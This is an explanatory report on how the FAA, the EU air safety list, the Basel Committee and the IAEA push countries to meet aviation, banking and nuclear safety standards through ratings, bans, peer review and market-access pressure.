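In January 1990 a Colombian airliner, Avianca Flight 52, ran out of fuel while waiting to land in New York and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 people. The FAA began to ask whether the governments that licensed foreign airlines were following ICAO's standards. Its staff made trial visits to 12 countries whose airlines wanted to fly to the United States, and in August 1992 it set up a permanent programme, International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA), according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment Program* (2016). The FAA started publishing the results in September 1994. By then it had found deficiencies in oversight at two-thirds of the authorities it had assessed, according to its policy statement in the Federal Register (2022).

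IASA assesses a country's aviation authority rather than its airlines. It uses the same eight critical elements as ICAO's auditors, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, so a country does not have to meet any stricter American rules.

A country gets its first assessment only after one of its airlines applies to fly to the United States or to join a code-share, in which an American airline sells seats under its own name on the foreign airline's flights. FAA inspectors then visit the country's aviation authority. The visit to Kazakhstan, whose flag carrier Air Astana wants American routes, took five days (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Completes Safety Audit of Kazakhstan Aviation System*). The inspectors hand over their findings, and the authority can send evidence that it has fixed the problems. The two sides then go through each finding, mark it open or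 closed, and sign a record of the discussion.

The country ends up in Category 1 if it meets ICAO standards and in Category 2 if it does not. The FAA's *IASA Results Definitions* lists five kinds of deficiency:

- missing laws or regulations
- too little expertise, money or organisation
- poorly trained technical staff
- inadequate guidance for inspectors
- poor records and weak continuing surveillance of airlines

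Any one of these is enough for the FAA to rate a country Category 2, so good legislation can't make up for bad surveillance as it can in ICAO's percentage score.

When a country is rated Category 2, its airlines that already serve the United States can continue at current levels, with extra FAA checks, but cannot expand or change their services. If the country has no service to the United States, its airlines cannot start one. American airlines must take their names off flights operated by the country's airlines. The country's airlines can get around these limits only by "wet-leasing" an aircraft, which means hiring it together with its crew, from an American airline or an approved one in a Category 1 country. The lessor's own authority then supervises the flight. The rating does not apply to domestic flights or flights to third countries.

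Freezing a country's airlines at their current number of US flights is a slightly odd safety measure. If the country's inspectors cannot be trusted to oversee new flights, it is hard to see why they can be trusted with the existing ones. The FAA partly addresses this by requiring extra checks on the existing flights. A freeze is also presumably easier to impose than a ban, because it strands no passengers, but it mainly penalizes airlines that are trying to grow.

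The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) lists 84 entries in its latest published ratings, from April 2025, and 80 of them are in Category 1. The four in Category 2 are Bangladesh, Russia, Venezuela and a joint authority for six small Eastern Caribbean states, including Grenada and St Lucia. More than 100 ICAO members have no rating.

### The European ban

The EU Air Safety List has existed since 2006, under Regulation 2111/2005. Evidence against an airline can come from inspections of foreign aircraft at European airports, from the checks that the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA) makes before foreign airlines can fly in, or from member states. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then tells the airline which facts count against it. The airline can read the documents, reply in writing, and speak to the Commission and the Air Safety Committee, a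 group of experts from the member states. After the Committee gives its opinion, the Commission issues a regulation that binds every member state.

The hearings can be thorough. The EU had banned all Armenian airlines in June 2020, and European experts spent five days in the country in September 2025 to see what had changed. They found new laws and motivated staff, but also that officials had certified a helicopter company using a crew-fatigue checklist written for aeroplanes. In November the Armenian authority told the Committee that it had closed 31 of the experts' 58 observations and that the rest were procedural. The ban stayed in place after the Committee could not verify any of the 31 and the Armenians conceded under questioning that they might have to look at several again, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2476* (2025).

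The Commission can ban a single airline or all the airlines of a country whose aviation authority it does not trust, and it can exempt individual airlines from a country-wide ban. It banned Angola's national carrier, TAAG, in 2007 and every other Angolan airline in 2008, then let TAAG back with restrictions in 2009 and without them in 2019. Angola's other airlines are still banned, apart from a helicopter operator. Such exceptions let a decent airline fly to Europe despite its government's failings, but Europeans then have to do part of the Angolan authority's job. In April 2025 EASA's auditors found 15 faults at TAAG, along with incomplete oversight by the Angolan authority, and EASA threatened to suspend the airline's permission to fly to Europe. It dropped the threat in June after accepting TAAG's plan to fix the problems.

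The 48th update, in June 2026, left 154 airlines banned, according to The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update* (2026). Of these, 126 are from 16 countries whose authorities the Commission considers inadequate, and 22 are Russian. The other six are banned individually, including Iraqi Airways and the newly listed Air Express Algeria. Two more airlines, Iran Air and North Korea's Air Koryo, can fly to the EU only with certain aircraft.

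The total of 154 makes the list look more powerful than it is, because a ban on a whole country covers everyone who holds an operating certificate there, including companies that would not fly to the EU anyway. Twelve of the 16 countries are in Africa. Tanzania's entries include several companies that take tourists over the Serengeti in hot-air balloons.

### Mexico loses its rating and wins it back

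The FAA moved Mexico to Category 2 in May 2021, which froze its airlines' American services at their existing level.

Suppose a Mexican airline flies once a day from Guadalajara to Los Angeles and has bought a second aircraft for the route. After the downgrade, it has to use that aircraft somewhere less profitable. An American competitor can still add flights, because the rating restricts only Mexican airlines. If the Mexican airline had a code-share, it also loses passengers who would have booked through its American partner and changed planes in Los Angeles. The downgrade also hurts passengers. When another downgrade began to look possible in 2026, specialists quoted in El Imparcial's *México podría volver a Categoría 2 ante la FAA* (2026) expected fewer flights to choose from and pressure on fares.

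The FAA faults the government, but the airline loses money, so the airline has a strong reason to press ministers to hire more inspectors. This method depends on the government caring about its airlines, or at least on the airlines having good access to ministers.

Mexico took 28 months to regain its Category 1 rating. The FAA signed agreements to provide technical help and sent expert teams several times to work with the Mexican authority on the problems behind the downgrade. The FAA restored the rating in September 2023 and the restrictions ended, according to AviTrader's *FAA reinstates Mexico’s category 1 aviation safety rating*.

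The FAA returned in August 2026, checked 339 items and reported 21 findings, which makes this case weaker evidence that market-access enforcement works. The findings concerned out-of-date rules and manuals, and the authority's training, inspections and staffing, according to Quadratín México's *La aviación mexicana recibe informe de la FAA con 21 observaciones* (2026). That is about 6% of the items if each finding concerns a different one, but the low percentage doesn't rule out a Category 2 rating, because a single serious deficiency is enough.

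The deputy minister for transport, Tania Carro, told a reporter that the findings were "the same as last time." Her ministry admitted that three FAA audits over 15 years had found the same problems: too little money, too few technical staff, outdated training for inspectors and outdated laws, according to El Financiero's *¿Adiós a la categoría 1?* (2026). Whatever changes Mexico made to regain its rating in 2023 evidently did not last.

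The threat of another downgrade got a quick response. In October 2026, within a week of the news about the 21 findings, the transport minister promised the authority a much larger budget and 100 more operational staff, according to *FAA-Herabstufung*, an article on the German site airliners.de. The FAA planned a follow-up visit for 16 to 18 December and a decision in February 2027.

 

A finance ministry seems to spend more on aviation safety oversight when the country could lose its American routes, and less once the rating is safe. Inspectors' salaries are easy to cut when no foreign audit is due. India may have done better. It fell to Category 2 in January 2014, returned to Category 1 in 2015 and kept the rating after an audit in 2021, according to EconoTimes' *FAA's Latest Published Results List Places India in Category 1* (2026).

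### Kyrgyzstan's twenty years

The EU banned Kyrgyzstan's airlines in October 2006 and lifted the ban in June 2026. Most of the progress the Commission describes came after the two sides renewed contact in 2023 and EASA began a programme of technical help. During 2025 the Kyrgyz parliament passed a new aviation code, and the country's aviation authority reported that it had doubled its staff in flight operations, licensing and airworthiness. The authority also put four airlines through a practice round of certification so that they and the inspectors could learn the new rules. Unusually for an EU regulation, the Commission's text praised the authority's director-general.

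Even then, the EU did not lift the ban. The new laws were not yet in force in October 2025, so the EU asked Kyrgyzstan to apply them, recertify its airlines and show that it had enough inspectors for the number of airlines it supervised. The EU would consider an inspection visit only after that.

The ban was in place for the whole period, so it alone cannot explain why reform came in 2025 and not in 2010. Outside help and a committed director probably mattered a lot. The ban may still have given them a goal, since reform was the only way for a Kyrgyz government to get flights to Europe.

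### Do the lists improve oversight?

IASA's early failure rate was two-thirds, but 90% of rated countries were in Category 1 by 2022. In a policy statement that year, the FAA called this change "broad evidence of the program's effectiveness".

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the FAA also removes countries from the list. Since 2013 it has dropped those with no flights to the United States, no code-shares and little contact with the FAA, at first after four years and now after two. Suppose it assesses 100 countries and 67 fail. If 60 of the failures never start flying to the United States and drop off, 33 of the remaining 40 are in Category 1. The pass rate has gone from 33% to over 80% and not one authority has improved. (The numbers are invented, and some authorities certainly did improve, Mexico's and India's among them.)

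The FAA's figures also lack a comparison group. ICAO's average audit score has been rising too, so some of these countries would probably have improved without IASA. A better test would compare the later ICAO scores of countries the FAA downgraded with those of countries that started out equally weak but had no American flights to lose. That test would still be flawed, because an authority at its lowest point is likely to improve anyway. Accident rates are the outcome people care about, but fatal crashes are so rare that a small country with a very poor regulator can go years without one.

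The Commission cites public opinion in support of the EU list. In a survey it published with the June 2026 update, 70% of Europeans considered the list effective and only 8% said they would still book with a listed airline (European Commission, *Commission updates EU Air Safety List*, 2026). But only 12% of travellers check the list before flying. What people say in a survey about an airline they know is banned is a poor guide to what they do when they need a domestic flight in Kathmandu and have never looked at the list.

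The evidence that threatening to restrict market access has an effect comes mainly from episodes like Mexico's, where a government that stood to lose flights found money for inspectors within days. Such episodes are decent evidence that the threat prompts a government to act, but much weaker evidence that oversight stays better afterwards.

### Is it fair?

Critics can object that nobody appointed the United States or the EU to judge other countries. The usual reply is that they apply standards the other country has itself accepted, and that the Chicago Convention requires states to recognise a certificate only if it meets those standards. This is a good reply, but applying a standard takes judgment, and the FAA and the EU sometimes disagree. The FAA's list has Suriname in Category 1, while the EU's December 2025 list bans every Surinamese airline. Bangladesh is in Category 2 on the FAA's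 list but absent from the EU's. Both could still be right, since the lists are months apart and the EU also looks at individual airlines, but the affected countries are left with conflicting assessments.

The complaint about politics is harder to dismiss because the FAA belongs to the US Department of Transportation, which has been in a dispute with Mexico over access to routes. According to CAPA's *Mexican carriers continue to face uncertainty on transborder routes*, the department had restricted Mexican airlines flying from Mexico City and lifted the restrictions while the FAA's audit was still under way. The Mexican columnist Garmendia (2026), in *La nueva auditoría de la FAA a la AFAC*, accepts that safety is not negotiable but objects to anyone using the Mexican aviation authority's failings against Mexico.

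The Mexican government admits the failings, so the FAA clearly did not invent them, but the timing of the audit could still be political. The FAA uses a risk analysis to choose which Category 1 countries to reassess. The factors it lists in the Federal Register include inquiries from Congress and the department's own "administrative emphasis items", along with more technical matters such as ICAO's audit findings. It would help if outsiders could read the audit. The FAA publishes the rating, but Mexico's authority has declared the audit documents secret for five years on grounds of national security, according to El Financiero's *¿Categoría 1 aérea en riesgo?* (2026). The EU is more transparent because its regulations explain the reasons for a decision at length.

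Political pressure can also protect a country. Under the 2022 policy, when the FAA gives notice that it will reassess a country over safety concerns, it immediately freezes that country's flights at current levels, partly to free itself from "external pressures to delay". The country's government then gains less by lobbying for a postponement, but its airlines are penalized before there has been any finding against the country.

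Market access also gives the United States and the EU little influence over countries whose airlines do not fly there. Of the 16 countries whose airlines the EU bans wholesale, only Suriname has an FAA rating. The other 15 have no rating to downgrade, and the FAA will not assess them until one of their airlines applies. Kazakhstan shows that the hope of new routes can lead a country to seek assessment voluntarily, but this incentive depends on having an ambitious airline, and the countries with the worst aviation authorities tend not to have one. Domestic passengers in those countries bear most of the risk and benefit least from the EU and FAA lists, so the EU's technical help matters, although a country has to want it.

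Finally, no country can put the same pressure on the United States that the United States puts on Mexico. ICAO audits the FAA as it does other countries' regulators, and any country could legally refuse American airlines whose certificates fell below the standard. But a small country such as Suriname would mostly hurt itself by closing its airports to American airlines. The EU has more bargaining power, and its inspectors check European airlines as well as foreign ones. For most countries, though, the only protection against poor regulation by the United States or the EU is that the other might notice it.

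## How do bank supervisors apply rules that have no legal force?

No treaty requires bank supervisors to turn the Basel Committee's standards into national rules. Members adopt them partly because they wrote them, and partly because other countries may keep their banks out if they don't. The United States and Britain used the threat of exclusion to get the first international agreement on bank capital, several years before the FAA began rating foreign aviation authorities.

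### How the Committee agrees a standard

The Basel Committee decides by consensus, according to BCBS, so a standard has to satisfy members whose banks compete with one another. It generally meets three times a year. Each member sends a senior official, such as a head of banking supervision or a deputy governor, who should have the authority to commit the institution. The Committee uses impact studies to help decide how strict to make a standard, according to its *Policy development and implementation review*. It must publish every draft for comment, normally for 90 days. Major decisions then go to the central bank governors and heads of supervision for endorsement.

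The institution that accepts a standard in Basel often also writes the national version. In October 2026, for example, India's central bank announced that the Committee's latest limit on bank borrowing would apply from 1 April, according to the Daily Pioneer's *RBI’s new bank leverage norms effective April 1* (2026).

A central banker who agrees to a standard can't bind a parliament, or a successor with different views. The final parts of Basel III, the current set of standards, were due in January 2023. According to the Basel Committee, only three quarters of members had published all the rules by 30 September 2026. The American proposal still had no deadline in May 2026 (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*).

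The Basel Committee covers most of the industry with a small membership. Its 28 jurisdictions hold 90% of the world's banking assets, according to its *RCAP Jurisdictional assessments*. When it considers new members, it looks at how much their banks matter to international stability.

### What the capital ratio measures

The Committee's best-known standard concerns capital, the part of a bank's funding that comes mainly from its owners, through shares they bought and profits they left in the bank. The bank lends this money out along with the rest of its funding, rather than holding it as cash. When borrowers default, the owners' money absorbs the losses before depositors lose anything.

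The rule compares capital with the bank's assets, after adjusting them for risk:

capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

To get the bottom half of this fraction, a supervisor multiplies each kind of loan or investment by a percentage that is higher for riskier kinds. The 1988 accord, now called Basel I, had only a few of these weights. Suppose a bank has assets of $100 million:

| Asset | Amount ($m) | 1988 weight | Risk-weighted amount ($m) |
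|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and bonds of rich-country governments | 15 | 0% | 0 |
| Loans to banks in rich countries | 25 | 20% | 5 |
| Home mortgages | 30 | 50% | 15 |
| Loans to companies | 30 | 100% | 30 |
| Total | 100 | | 50 |

The accord's minimum was 8%, so this bank needs $4 million of capital. If it has $5 million and owes the other $95 million to depositors and lenders, its ratio is 10%.

Now suppose some of the companies fail and the bank writes off $1.5 million. Its capital falls to $3.5 million and its risk-weighted assets to $48.5 million, so the ratio drops to 7.2%. To get back to 8%, the bank could ask shareholders for about $400,000, or it could wait for companies to repay $4.75 million of loans and put the money into government bonds. The second option protects depositors, but companies can borrow less, and in a recession many banks may do the same thing at once.

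The 1988 weights were crude because they treated a loan to a solid multinational the same as a loan to a struggling restaurant, so a bank could take more risk and earn more interest without needing more capital. Basel II, published in 2004, let supervisors tie the weights to credit ratings, such as 20% for a company rated AA and 150% for one rated below BB−. Banks could also calculate the risk with their own models if their supervisors approved. Under Basel II, supervisors also had to review how each bank assessed its own capital needs, and banks had to disclose more to investors.

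At the height of the 2008 crisis, many people no longer believed banks' reported capital ratios, according to the BIS. Basel III raised the minimum for the best kind of capital, ordinary shares and retained profits, from 2% of risk-weighted assets to 4.5%. It added a buffer of 2.5%, and a bank that dips into it must limit payments such as dividends. It also requires banks to hold enough cash, or assets they can sell quickly, to get through 30 days of stress.

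Basel III also relies less on risk weights. Under its leverage ratio, capital must be at least 3% of a bank's total exposures, whatever their risk. A bank holding only $100 million of rich-country government bonds needed no capital for them under the 1988 credit-risk rules, but now needs $3 million. Since 2017 the standards have included an "output floor", which stops a bank from using its own models to cut its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. Members are phasing in the floor.

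### How Japan came to accept the 1988 accord

In 1982 Mexico could not keep up payments on its debts, and other Latin American countries soon had the same problem. Large American banks had lent these countries a great deal and had little capital to absorb the losses. In 1983 the US Congress agreed to give the International Monetary Fund (IMF) more money for the crisis, and it also told American regulators to strengthen banks' capital and to encourage other countries to do the same. American banks complained that they would lose business to Japanese rivals, which operated with less capital.

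Talks in Basel were slow, partly because members defined capital differently. In January 1987 American regulators and the Bank of England announced a joint proposal for a capital standard without waiting for the others. The implied threat was that foreign banks might have to meet the standard to expand in New York or London. Japanese banks needed access to both cities, and Japan came to terms with the two governments during 1987. The Basel Committee published a draft in December, and the central bank governors approved the accord in July 1988.

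Japan did get a concession. Its banks owned shares they had bought cheaply decades earlier, and the accord let banks count 45% of the unrealised gains on such shares as capital. This looked generous until Tokyo share prices crashed in 1990 and much of that capital disappeared.

Political scientists disagree about what the accord was for. In *Resolving the Regulator's Dilemma*, Ethan Kapstein (1989) started from the problem that all supervisors wanted safer banks, but a country that raised its capital requirements alone would put its own banks at a disadvantage. A common minimum solved this problem, although Kapstein also gave American and British power a large role in his explanation.

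Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, saw the accord as a way to shift costs to foreigners. In their account, American politicians had to satisfy voters angry about bank bailouts but didn't want to handicap American banks, so they pushed for rules that would burden Japanese banks as well. Japan would have been better off with no accord, but refusing one now meant risking its access to the American market.

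The accord was meant both to strengthen banks and to remove unfair competition, according to BIS, so the dispute is about which aim mattered more. The timing supports Oatley and Nabors, since years of discussion had produced no common standard before the Anglo-American deal. The evidence on who paid supports them less. In *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks*, John Wagster (1996) found that shareholders in Japanese banks gained from the news about the accord as it took shape. Investors may have been wrong, because they could not know that the Tokyo market was about to crash.

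### Home and host supervisors

A minimum ratio does little good unless someone supervises the whole bank. In 1975 the Committee issued a paper, soon known as the Concordat, on how home and host supervisors should divide the work so that no foreign office of a bank escaped supervision.

The split depends on whether the foreign office is a branch, which is legally part of the parent bank, or a subsidiary, which is a separate company with its own capital. Suppose the Madrid bank with a subsidiary in Mexico City also had a branch in London. Under the Concordat, Mexico was mainly responsible for checking whether the subsidiary was solvent, and Spain for checking whether the bank, including its London branch, was solvent. Mexico and Britain, as hosts, monitored whether the local offices had enough ready cash.

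This allowed a banking group to count the same capital twice. Suppose the Spanish parent has $10 million of capital and spends all of it on shares in the Mexican subsidiary. The parent and the subsidiary each report $10 million of capital, but there is only $10 million to absorb the losses of both. To prevent this, the home supervisor adds up the whole group as if it were one bank, which is called consolidated supervision. The Committee added this to the Concordat in 1983, after the Italian bank Banco Ambrosiano collapsed and neither Italy nor Luxembourg accepted responsibility for its Luxembourg holding company.

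### The collapse of BCCI

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) showed that the revised Concordat could still fail. Its holding company was in Luxembourg, and its two main banking subsidiaries were in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands. BCCI's managers ran much of the business from London, and the bank had offices in about 70 countries.

Luxembourg was formally BCCI's home supervisor, but it had little means of checking a group that did nearly all its business elsewhere. Until 1987, different accounting firms audited the Luxembourg and Cayman banks. Nobody examined a full set of the group's books, so BCCI could hide losses by moving them between its parts.

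In the late 1980s several bank supervisors formed a group to pool what they knew about BCCI, but none of them was responsible for the whole bank. In 1991 the Bank of England received an auditors' report describing fraud on a huge scale, and on 5 July supervisors in several countries closed BCCI's offices.

Host countries then began to ask for proof that foreign banks were supervised at home. A US law of December 1991 generally requires a foreign bank that wants an American branch to show that its home authority supervises the whole group. In July 1992 the Committee adopted similar minimum standards. Under these, both home and host supervisors should approve a new foreign office, and a host that finds home supervision inadequate can restrict the bank or refuse it entry. The Committee also invited non-member supervisors to endorse the standards.

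This protection works only if the host country is free to refuse a foreign bank. Britain had little freedom to refuse banks from the European Economic Area, which includes Iceland. The Icelandic bank Landsbanki used its home licence to collect deposits from about 300,000 British savers through a London branch, under the name Icesave. When Landsbanki failed in October 2008, Iceland's deposit insurance fund could not pay the savers, so the British government paid them instead.

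### Supervisory colleges

After the 2008 financial crisis, the G20, a group of large economies, called for every major international bank to have a supervisory college. In this standing group, the bank's home supervisor brings together supervisors from the other main countries where the bank operates. They exchange inspection findings, compare their views of the bank's risks, plan joint work and prepare for a crisis.

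Suppose the Mexican supervisor notices that the Madrid bank's subsidiary relies heavily on short-term dollar loans. The subsidiary's managers say that the parent would send dollars in an emergency. At the supervisory college, the Mexican supervisor can ask the Spanish supervisor whether the parent has those dollars. Supervisors from other host countries may have been told that the same dollars would go to their subsidiaries.

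A supervisory college usually can't overrule its members. The EU goes further by requiring supervisors to try to reach a joint decision on a cross-border bank's capital, with the European Banking Authority as mediator. Cooperation is hardest when a bank is close to failing, because the home supervisor wants money to flow to the parent and each host wants to keep it for local depositors. The home supervisor may also not invite the supervisor of a small host country, because a subsidiary can be the largest bank in that country but a tiny part of the group.

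### Why other countries adopt the rules

Nearly every country with internationally active banks adopted the 1988 accord, according to the BIS, although most had no seat on the Committee. One reason is that adoption helps their banks enter foreign financial centres. If a Nigerian bank wants to open a branch in New York, American officials will look at how Nigeria supervises it, and that supervision is easier to explain if it follows rules the officials already know.

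Lenders and credit rating agencies also give banks a reason to follow international standards. An investor choosing between banks in Lagos and São Paulo wants their capital ratios to be roughly comparable. A bank that reports only a local measure may seem to be hiding something and have to pay more to borrow. Banks that want to do business abroad may therefore ask their own governments for stricter rules, much as Mexican airlines have reason to ask for more inspectors.

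The IMF and World Bank add official pressure by assessing countries' financial systems. Their assessors grade supervision against the Committee's *Core principles for effective banking supervision*. There are now 29 principles, which cover matters such as whether supervisors have enough power and step in early. The principles don't oblige non-members to adopt Basel III, but a poor grade may worry investors, and a government that needs an IMF loan may have to promise reforms.

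The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 set up in 2009, coordinates much of this work. Its members include the Basel Committee, finance ministries, central banks, the IMF and bodies that set standards for other parts of finance. The FSB monitors whether countries carry out the reforms they agreed to, runs its own peer reviews and publishes a yearly list of banks so large that they need extra capital. According to the FSB (2026), it brings together authorities from 24 jurisdictions and reaches about 70 more through regional groups. Like the Committee, it relies on persuasion. In August 2026 its chair, Andrew Bailey, called on authorities to support the safe release of frontier AI models because of the risk of cyberattacks. At the time, the FSB was still looking at what it could do within its own mandate.

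Adopting Basel rules to win approval abroad can be a poor use of scarce supervisors. *The Politics of Banking Regulation in Developing Countries* (Jones et al., 2020) found that some governments adopted complicated standards to attract investment or help their banks expand abroad, even when those standards suited local conditions badly. Ethiopia, which kept foreign banks out and whose own banks did not operate abroad, showed little interest in the newer standards.

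### How members grade one another

The Basel Committee has reviewed its members' rules since 2012 under its Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP). A review takes about a year, according to the Committee's *RCAP Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025). The country first assesses itself. Experts from other members then go through its rules line by line, with two people on each part. If a rule is weaker than the standard, they estimate how much difference this makes, using data from a sample of banks that normally hold at least 60% of the relevant banking assets. A separate team checks the draft, and the full Committee approves the report by consensus. The country under review can comment but takes no part in the decision.

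The grade reflects how much harm the weaker rules could do to financial stability or to fair competition between international banks:

- compliant: no impact
- largely compliant: limited impact
- partially non-compliant: significant impact
- non-compliant: severe impact, or the country has not adopted the standard

Strictness in one area, such as company loans, can't make up for leniency in another, such as mortgages. A country that has not published its final rules by a set date (1 January 2028 for the latest revisions to risk weights) is temporarily graded "non-compliant".

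Much of the benefit of a review probably comes before it is published, because reviewers take account of rules that a country fixes before a cut-off date. South Korea amended its rules during a review of its leverage ratio and received the top grade in October 2026. HuffPost Korea (2026) reported in its headline that the country had beaten Britain and Canada. Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025) reported that Britain had been graded "largely compliant" on two other standards. Officials who meet their foreign counterparts several times a year may well care more about such comparisons than the public does.

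NCAER's *Basel Committee at 50* reports complaints from some members that the reviews are too mechanical. The American Bankers Association, a lobby group, made a similar complaint through Carney's *Modernizing the Basel Committee's RCAP* (2025), which calls for reviewers to recognise outcomes instead of checking boxes. Banks have an interest in gentler reviews, but the complaint has some merit, and the current handbook repeatedly tells reviewers to put substance before wording.

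A bigger limitation is that RCAP covers only the rules. Unlike ICAO's auditors, the Committee's reviewers do not examine how well a country supervises its industry, so a country with excellent rules and very weak supervision could still be rated "compliant". The Committee leaves supervision to the IMF and World Bank assessments. Supervision mattered a great deal in the bank failures of 2023.

Members also have a reason to go easy on one another, since each will be reviewed in turn. In 2025 the Committee softened the name of its third grade from "materially non-compliant" to "partially non-compliant". The EU had received that grade for its capital rules in 2014, and no other member closed its market to European banks.

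## Why does the IAEA write nuclear safety standards but not enforce them?

Governments review one another's nuclear safety work, much as Basel Committee members review one another's banking rules. But a country with a weak nuclear regulator does not risk losing access to a foreign market, because power stations sell most of their electricity at home. Airlines and banks, by contrast, want to land planes or open branches in cities such as New York. The IAEA has inspectors, but they look only for missing nuclear material that could be used in bombs.

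### Weapons inspectors and safety advisers

Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 without nuclear weapons promised not to build any and to let the IAEA check. These checks, known as safeguards, resemble a warehouse audit. Suppose a power station starts the year with 500 fuel assemblies, receives 60 and ships out 50. It should have 510. IAEA inspectors count them, compare the total with the operator's records, and look at the seals and cameras they left on their last visit. If they find only 500, the government has to explain where the other ten went.

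The IAEA's Board of Governors, which has 35 member states, can find a country in breach of its safeguards agreement and report it to the UN Security Council. The Board reported Iran in February 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. So even with weapons, the IAEA detects breaches but leaves punishment to governments. This doesn't always stop a country from building a bomb. North Korea, which the Board reported in 1993, tested one in 2006.

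The IAEA's statute lets the agency apply its safety standards to a state's nuclear activities only if the state asks (quoted in Colgan, Delattre and Pinak). So an IAEA inspector who notices rust on a nuclear power station's emergency generators cannot order a repair.

### Three levels of standards

The safety standards come in three levels. The Safety Fundamentals are a single document that sets out ten principles and one objective, to protect people and the environment from radiation. The second level is the Safety Requirements, seven general sets and seven specific ones, which use the word "shall". Safety Guides recommend ways to meet the requirements and use "should".

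Emergency power shows how the levels fit together. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so its cooling pumps usually need electricity even if the grid has failed. One of the ten principles calls for all practical efforts to prevent accidents. A requirement on reactor design adds that a plant shall have an emergency power supply, and a guide recommends how to design and test one. The national regulator turns this into something an operator can break, such as a rule that the plant must have two diesel generators and start each of them once a month. (Those numbers are invented.)

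IAEA staff draft each standard. Five committees of national experts, each covering its own field, review the drafts, and member states comment on them. A Commission on Safety Standards endorses every text, and the Fundamentals and Requirements also need the approval of the Board of Governors, according to Madsen. The process takes several years. Many of the people involved work for the regulators that will use the standards, which probably helps explain why countries use them even though they are free to ignore them. Britain's regulator, for example, checked its own safety principles against the IAEA's standards, according to ONR's *The IAEA's International Safety Standards*.

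### Treaties without penalties

The treaty on notification that governments adopted after Chernobyl is binding, but it lets the country that had the accident judge whether radioactive material may cross a border and affect safety in another country. If its officials think it may, they must report the time, place and nature of the accident "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA. Under the companion treaty on assistance, countries that receive a request decide whether to send help, and the country that asked directs the foreign teams on its territory. Neither treaty sets a penalty for failing to report an accident.

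The Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994 covers civil power stations on land. Each party must give its regulator enough money and staff and keep it separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power. The party must also assess its plants and improve or shut down any that fall short. Every three years, it must submit a report on these obligations for other parties to review (ONR, 2026).

Reports for the April 2026 review meeting were due seven months ahead. Other countries then had until December to send written questions, and the reporting country had until March to answer. Suppose Austria, which has no nuclear power but has several foreign reactors near its borders, asks the Czech Republic how a plant would cool its fuel if both the grid and the diesel generators failed. A Czech official has to answer in writing and may have to defend the answer to foreign experts in Vienna. Parties sent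 5,481 such questions and answered 96% of them on time, according to the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026).

At the meeting the parties split into seven groups, which mix countries with large nuclear programmes and countries with none. Each group goes through its members' reports and agrees by consensus on a review of each country. This procedure is softer than the Basel Committee's, which excludes the country under review from the decision. In 2026 the groups made 57 suggestions in total, which isn't many for 98 parties.

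Thirteen parties submitted no report, but none of them has a nuclear power station. Bangladesh is more worrying because it was building its first one and did not answer the questions it was asked. Iran, which has a power reactor at Bushehr, never joined the convention, although it accepted IAEA weapons inspections in the 1970s.

Reviewers who depend on national reports also have little to work with when a foreign army holds a plant, as the war in Ukraine has shown. Russia occupies the Zaporizhzhya nuclear power plant, the largest in Europe, and tried to report on it as if it were Russian. The UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) rejected this and insisted that only Ukraine may report on the plant. Ukraine is surely right about the law, but its regulator can't properly control the plant during the occupation.

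### Missions by invitation

Reports depend on the frankness of the officials who write them, so the IAEA also organises visits. Its missions to regulators are made up of senior regulators from other countries. The host first assesses itself against the IAEA's requirements, and the visitors then spend about two weeks interviewing officials, reading procedures and watching inspectors at work. Other missions go to power stations to review areas such as maintenance, training and how operators behave in the control room. Each team recommends improvements, and a follow-up team usually visits within a few years to see what the host has done.

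Countries with the most to hide may not invite a review. The EU has partly addressed this by requiring its members to invite a review of their regulators at least once every ten years, though the reviewers still can't order changes.

### Why accept inspectors for bombs but not for meltdowns?

Governments have never given one agreed reason, but the most powerful ones had much less to lose from weapons inspections than from safety inspections. The Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China from the full inspections it imposes on everyone else, and the American and Soviet governments did most of the drafting. A safety inspectorate with the power to enforce standards would have to spend much of its time in the United States, France, China and Russia, because most reactors are there.

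The two dangers also give governments different motives to cheat. A government may gain from secretly building a bomb while its neighbours lose, but a dangerous reactor puts its own people at risk first. Other governments can therefore assume that it already has good reason to be careful. Chernobyl showed that this incentive does not reliably protect neighbouring countries, which also received fallout.

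Enforcing safety standards would also require harder judgements than counting fuel assemblies does. Counting takes skill, but it produces a number and costs the operator little. Deciding whether a thirty-year-old plant needs a higher flood wall means judging the risk of rare events, and requiring one may cost hundreds of millions of dollars. If an international inspector approved the existing wall and a flood then destroyed the reactor, the operator and the national regulator could both blame the inspector. The IAEA's principles give the operator prime responsibility for safety, partly to avoid this.

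Foreign governments have occasionally forced a country to close reactors when they could withhold something it wanted. Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia shut down old Soviet-designed reactors as a condition of joining the EU. This was a form of market-access enforcement, which the EU can use only on countries that want to join.

### How the Swiss proposal became a declaration

In December 2013, after the Fukushima disaster, Switzerland proposed to amend the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Countries would have had to design and build new plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened anyway, to avoid releases that contaminate land for a long time. Under the amendment, these objectives "shall also be applied to existing plants" to identify and carry out appropriate improvements. This was the expensive part, because countries might have had to upgrade the reactors they already had as well as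 design better ones in future.

Two thirds of the parties voting in April 2014 agreed to hold a conference on the amendment. Russia and the United States opposed it, according to diplomats cited in *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (Nasralla, 2015). Opponents said that national parliaments would take years to approve an amendment, delaying real improvements, and that stricter duties might deter countries already reluctant to submit to peer review. An amendment would also have bound only the countries that ratified it, and Rafael Grossi, the Argentine ambassador who chaired the talks, warned against a "two tiered" system.

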